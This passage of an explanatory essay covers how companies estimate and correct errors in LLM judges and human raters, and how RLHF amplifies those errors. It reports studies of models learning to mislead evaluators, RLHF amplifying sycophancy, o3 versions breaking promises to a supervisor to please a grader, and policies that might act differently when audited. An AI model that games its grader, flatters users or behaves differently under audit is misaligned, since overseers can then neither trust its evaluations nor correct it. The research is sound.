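Gao and colleagues describe the correction as effective in most cases, which seems generous because it helped on three datasets, one of them by 0.2 points, and did harm on two. On the story and summary datasets, the six judges were two models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with three prompts each, so their errors were unlikely to be independent. The correction generally beat the raw win rate once people had labeled about 30% of the answer pairs, but by then the company would already have a large audit.

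Kohli's results for newer judges are similar. Dawid and Skene's method picked the right label for 70.7% of items on the main dataset, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On three other datasets, the method ranged from 0.1 percentage points worse than majority vote to 0.8 points better.

Asking one judge repeatedly creates the same problem. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models on whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times under each of three prompts. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, those ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that wrongly approved an answer usually did so repeatedly.

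A standard latent class model treats ten identical verdicts as strong evidence that the judge is accurate. It underestimated the judges' total error (the false approval rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, typically by 31 points. Its 95% interval for the false approval rate never contained the correct value.

Zhang and Martinez's remedy is to let each answer have its own chance of approval, which varies around the average for good or bad answers. On the balanced dataset, the new intervals contained the correct false approval rate in 19 of 21 cases, but they were about 53 points wide on average and so not very informative.

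This model estimated the share of right answers more accurately when the judge's J was high. Its average error was 2.7 points when J was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when J was below 0.2. Zhang and Martinez recommend first estimating J from a small set of trusted labels, so even the improved model needs an audit before anyone can rely on it.

A company that only wants to know which policy is best may not need the true share of good answers. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that a single judge giving yes-or-no verdicts will rank policies correctly, given enough answers, if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every policy. Under these conditions, a policy with a larger share of good answers gets a larger share of approvals.

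Surprisingly, this stops being true when the judge gives scores from 1 to 3. Suppose it scores two policies as follows:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Policy Y | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.1 |

If the judge is accurate, Y is better. But suppose it gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 1, and makes no other mistakes. Then 20% of X's answers and 60% of Y's deserve a 1, and the true averages are 1.9 for X and 1.8 for Y. The judge has the same error rates for both policies but still ranks them in the wrong order. We can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

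Vossler and colleagues built a statistical model that allows for uncertainty about the judges, then tested it on five benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its 95% intervals contained a policy's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for intervals that allowed only for sampling error. The rankings were about equally accurate, with correlations to the true ranking of 0.916 and 0.922.

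Their model can also show how much a ranking depends on the assumption that judges treat every policy alike. When they relaxed that assumption, the rankings on GPQA and two other benchmarks barely changed. On MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77. A company could run this check before deciding whether a ranking needs expert grades.

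### What the disagreements can still tell a company

Latent class models are good at finding careless raters. Someone who clicks without reading makes mistakes unrelated to other raters' mistakes, so the independence assumption roughly holds for her, and her estimated J will be close to zero. The company should still check some of her rejections before dropping her, because a rater who is the only one to catch polished but flawed answers can also get a low estimate.

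Disagreements between judges also set a minimum error rate, even if the judges' errors aren't independent. If two judges disagree on 30% of answers, at least one of them is wrong on each of those answers, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this reasoning by finding every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' verdicts, including those in which they share mistakes. But agreement doesn't set a maximum error rate, because two judges who always agree could both be right every time or wrong every time.

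A company can also use agreement among judges to decide which answers its experts should grade. On Kohli's main dataset, the majority was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed, compared with 9% of the unanimous ones. Experts should therefore grade a larger fraction of the disputed items than of the unanimous ones, as long as the company weights each group by its true size when it calculates the overall error rate.

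But the experts can't skip the unanimous items. In the polished-answer example, every mistake is a unanimous approval, so experts who graded only disagreements would have nothing to grade. An expert who graded ten randomly chosen approved answers would have a 97% chance of finding at least one bad one, which would show that the raters weren't perfect.

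## What changes when the corrected signal is used for training

Experts, delayed outcomes, held-out raters and statistical models can help a company correct its estimate of how good a policy's answers are. But the company also trains on the labels, so they determine which answers the next policy writes.

If a reward model overrates confident answers, the next policy trained against it will write more of them. Flu surveillance has no real equivalent of this effect. Google's overestimates of flu in 2013, for example, didn't make more people ill.

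Google's suggested searches may have created a partial feedback loop, but they affected the searches used as a proxy for flu, not the clinics' count, and Google didn't choose the suggestions for their effect on the estimate. For this to resemble training on human feedback, Google would have had to try thousands of page designs and keep the ones that produced the highest flu estimates.

### The old correction after training

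The rater in the audit example approves 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. She approves 70% of the policy's answers, which the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects to 67% good. The company now trains the policy on her labels, and her approval rate rises to 75%. With the old error rates, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.75 + 0.7 - 1}{0.9 + 0.7 - 1} = 0.75$$

so the policy seems to have improved by eight points. But suppose its bad answers have become harder to spot, and she now rejects only half of them. The correct calculation is

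$$\frac{0.75 + 0.5 - 1}{0.9 + 0.5 - 1} = 0.625$$

and the policy has become worse. Prediction-powered inference makes a similar mistake if the company keeps the old audit, since its estimate rises from 66.5% to 71.5%.

The rater's standards needn't have changed at all. Suppose she has always rejected 90% of plainly bad answers and 30% of bad but polished ones. Her specificity then depends on which kind the policy writes:

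| Out of 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 667 | 625 |
| Plainly bad | 222 | 125 |
| Bad but polished | 111 | 250 |
| Good answers she approves | 600 | 562 |
| Bad answers she approves | 100 | 188 |

If the company asked her to rate last month's answers again, it would find no drift.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured a fall in specificity of almost this size in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a small model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed the two simplest automatic tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people checking programs in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each. Ten students then had up to ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

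Training raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share of correct programs. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs the students wrongly approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, so specificity fell from about 70% to 52%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first one.

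The same thing happened in a reading task with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, where wrongful approvals rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The evaluators in both tasks had only minutes, and the models were weak by current standards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

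### Why training finds the errors

A simple way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the company keeps the one with the highest score. If each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, the winning score will usually overstate the answer's quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate by how much in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores two points above the mean has an expected quality only one point above the mean.

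Random errors like these slow improvement down without reversing it. Systematic errors do more harm because the policy can exploit them on one prompt after another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the effect for training that maximizes reward while penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point. Ideally, such training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that depends on its reward $r(y)$:

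$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. For any behavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, let $g(y)$ be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Its frequency then changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(g(y),\, e^{\beta r(y)}\right)}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r(y)}}$$

with both the covariance and the average taken over the old policy's answers. The behavior becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have larger factors than the ones that don't.

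Suppose a user states a false belief, and the policy agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer two times out of three. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is then 0.69 higher, and at a strength of 1 its factor is twice as large. Taking the factors as 2 and 1, their average is 1.4 and the covariance is 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.24. Agreement therefore rises by 0.24 / 1.4, or 17 points. Stronger optimization raises it further:

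| Strength of optimization | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 5 | 96% |

The raters favored agreement by only two to one, but the policy ends up agreeing almost every time. Much smaller biases can grow too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that training may amplify the effects of rater strain. If strained raters chose the comforting answer 53% of the time, and the policy started out giving it half the time, training at a strength of 10 would raise the policy's rate to 77%.

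Errors that cancel before training may not cancel afterward. Suppose a judge overrates agreeing answers by 10 points and underrates the rest by 10. If half the answers agree, the errors average zero and the policy passes the transport test that Landesberg and Narayan use. If training then raises the share of agreeing answers to 80%, the average error becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. The test is therefore worth running on subgroups of answers before training.

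Average rewards can mislead in a similar way. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while agreeing answers earn 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time. Agreement has a lower average reward, 0.5, and weak training makes it rarer. But at a training strength of 1, the few agreeing answers with a reward of 5 are reinforced so much that agreement rises from 40% to 79%.

To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer. Each question came with 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. The replies were somewhat artificial, because the researchers instructed a model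 to agree or disagree. Even so, the result suggests that optimization often pushes a policy toward the truth, and that a company needs to identify the prompts on which it doesn't.

### When the true score starts to fall

Tracking the true score throughout training would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and defined its scores as the true ones. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models.

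At first, both scores rose. Then the small model's score kept rising while the true score fell, which they call *overoptimization*. For best-of-n, the true gain followed the formula

$$\text{gain} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given reward model. The distance $d$ is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance it has vanished. The researchers settled on this formula using up to 1,000 candidate answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gain followed a similar formula with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

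Larger reward models and more labels gave better true scores. But a company that sees only the reward model's score can't tell when the true score has peaked.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how far extra labels go. A model with 70 billion parameters played the raters, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gain roughly followed

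$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the company allows. The logarithm appears because optimizing resembles picking the highest of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9.

Ignoring constants, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 40%. A company would need to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million, to make good use of twice the KL divergence. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but it also implies rapidly diminishing returns.

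Both experiments leave out mistakes by the raters, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge about their own. In practice, raters make errors about which answers are good, and the reward model adds its own errors about what raters prefer. More labels from the same raters reduce only the reward model's errors.

### Policies that learn to please the grader

A policy can exploit a reward's errors without representing that it is being graded. It can also learn to predict what the grader will reward and act on that prediction. This second behavior is hard to detect because the policy acts as its developers intended whenever the grader rewards what they intended.

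Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones, while the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy writes code the way its grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

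They first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to complete a coding task. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always had the opposite preference from the grader.

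| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, whether the model kept its word depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, also grew during training, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Højmark and colleagues tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, in its original form and in a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

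These weren't released versions of o3, and the grader in the documents was an automated one for code. The results therefore don't show how strongly a finished chatbot caters to human raters, only that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce this behavior. An audit of such a policy could give misleading results if the policy detects the audit and answers more carefully than usual. Disease surveillance doesn't have this problem, because a virus doesn't act differently in clinics that report to ILINet.

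### The cost of an audit every round

Since training can change a rater's error rates, a company needs a new audit after each round. Suppose it wants to detect a shift of 0.05 in a calibrated judge's mean error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. The number of expert grades it needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.4^2}{0.05^2} \approx 500$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. A spread of 0.4 is realistic for yes-or-no verdicts. In the running example, the rater misjudges 17% of the answers before training, which gives a spread of 0.41.

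A company that releases a model every month or two can reasonably collect 500 grades for each release. Cursor, which can release about 34 versions of Composer a week, would need about 17,000 grades a week. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for 70 experts. The tests would also raise one or two false alarms a week even if the judge's errors never changed.

Large shifts take fewer grades to detect. The rater in the example overrated the policy by 3 points before training and by 12.5 points afterward, and about 200 grades would usually reveal the difference. Gradual drift is harder to detect. If every round adds 0.01 to the judge's mean error, an audit of 500 answers has less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting any single round's change, but after ten rounds the total is 0.10. The company should therefore test each new policy against the original calibration, not just against the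 previous round.

### Audit labels that become training data

Expert grades are the best labels a company has, so it will be tempted to train on them. Once it does, the grades no longer provide an independent check.

Choosing the reward model that scores best on a set of expert comparisons tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a company has 20 reward models that all pick the better answer 70% of the time, and tests them on the same 500 expert comparisons. Each measured accuracy will typically be off by about two points. If those errors are independent, the highest of the 20 will be around 74%, although that model would score about 70% on a new set of comparisons. Training a policy to maximize reward has a similar effect, because it favors answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Aouad and colleagues trace part of the mathematics of overoptimization to earlier research on the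 bias from reusing data.

Flu researchers can refit their models on every official figure because a new one always follows. When ARGO estimates this week's ILI, the official figure used to check the estimate doesn't exist yet. A company can imitate this by using each audit to check the current policy before adding the grades to its training data. It then needs 500 new grades to check the next policy.

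New grades from the same experts aren't fully independent either. If the experts wrongly approve 5% of bad answers, training on their grades rewards the policy for writing more answers like those, which the experts will also approve in the next audit. ILINet misses people who stay home with the flu, but fitting a nowcast to it doesn't make more people stay home. A company can partly protect itself by reserving some experts for audits and never training on their grades, or by checking facts and running code instead of relying on anyone's impression.

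### Smaller steps, fixed judges and extra rewards

Companies commonly penalize a policy for moving too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. The policy didn't move as far, but at any given distance its true score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Stopping early is still useful if the company knows roughly where the true score peaks, and it needs true scores to find that out.

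Another suggestion is to freeze the judge. Its standards then can't drift, so scores from different months are comparable, which is a good reason to use a fixed judge for measurement. But using a fixed judge as a training target gives the policy many rounds to find the same errors in the judge, which may be what happened with the cautious judge in Kongsilp's simulated shop. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were also fixed during optimization.

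Using several reward models can help if their errors differ. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training and built a new reward model in each. With very small reward models, averaging the scores from all the rounds worked no better than using the newest model alone. With models about twice as large, averaging the scores or using the lowest one came close to the best method they found. But reward models trained on the same raters will share those raters' biases, and averaging won't remove them.

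If the company knows about a bias, it can add a reward that counteracts it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.69 would cancel the raters' bias exactly and keep agreement at 40%. This requires a detector for such answers, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. An extra reward can also do harm, as the thumbs-up reward did in GPT-4o.

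In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the most effective method was to collect fresh labels on each new policy and train the next reward model on all the labels collected so far. In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy had moved far enough. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar distances. Gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. The leveling off roughly fits a prediction by Gao and colleagues that the benefit of splitting training into rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to sixteen.

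Restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable than continuing from the latest one, because badly overoptimized policies rarely recovered. A company should therefore keep its original policy so that it can return to it when an audit fails.

The labels in these experiments came from a model whose judgments were defined as correct. The students in Wen and colleagues' study also judged a new policy's programs, but they approved nearly half of the wrong ones. Another reward model trained on their verdicts would have rewarded the same kind of wrong program again. Fresh labels from ordinary raters can keep a reward model consistent with those raters' current judgments, but the company still needs fresh expert grades to find out whether the raters are right.

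The experts should grade answers drawn at random from ordinary conversations that have already ended, because this makes it harder for a policy to behave differently under audit.
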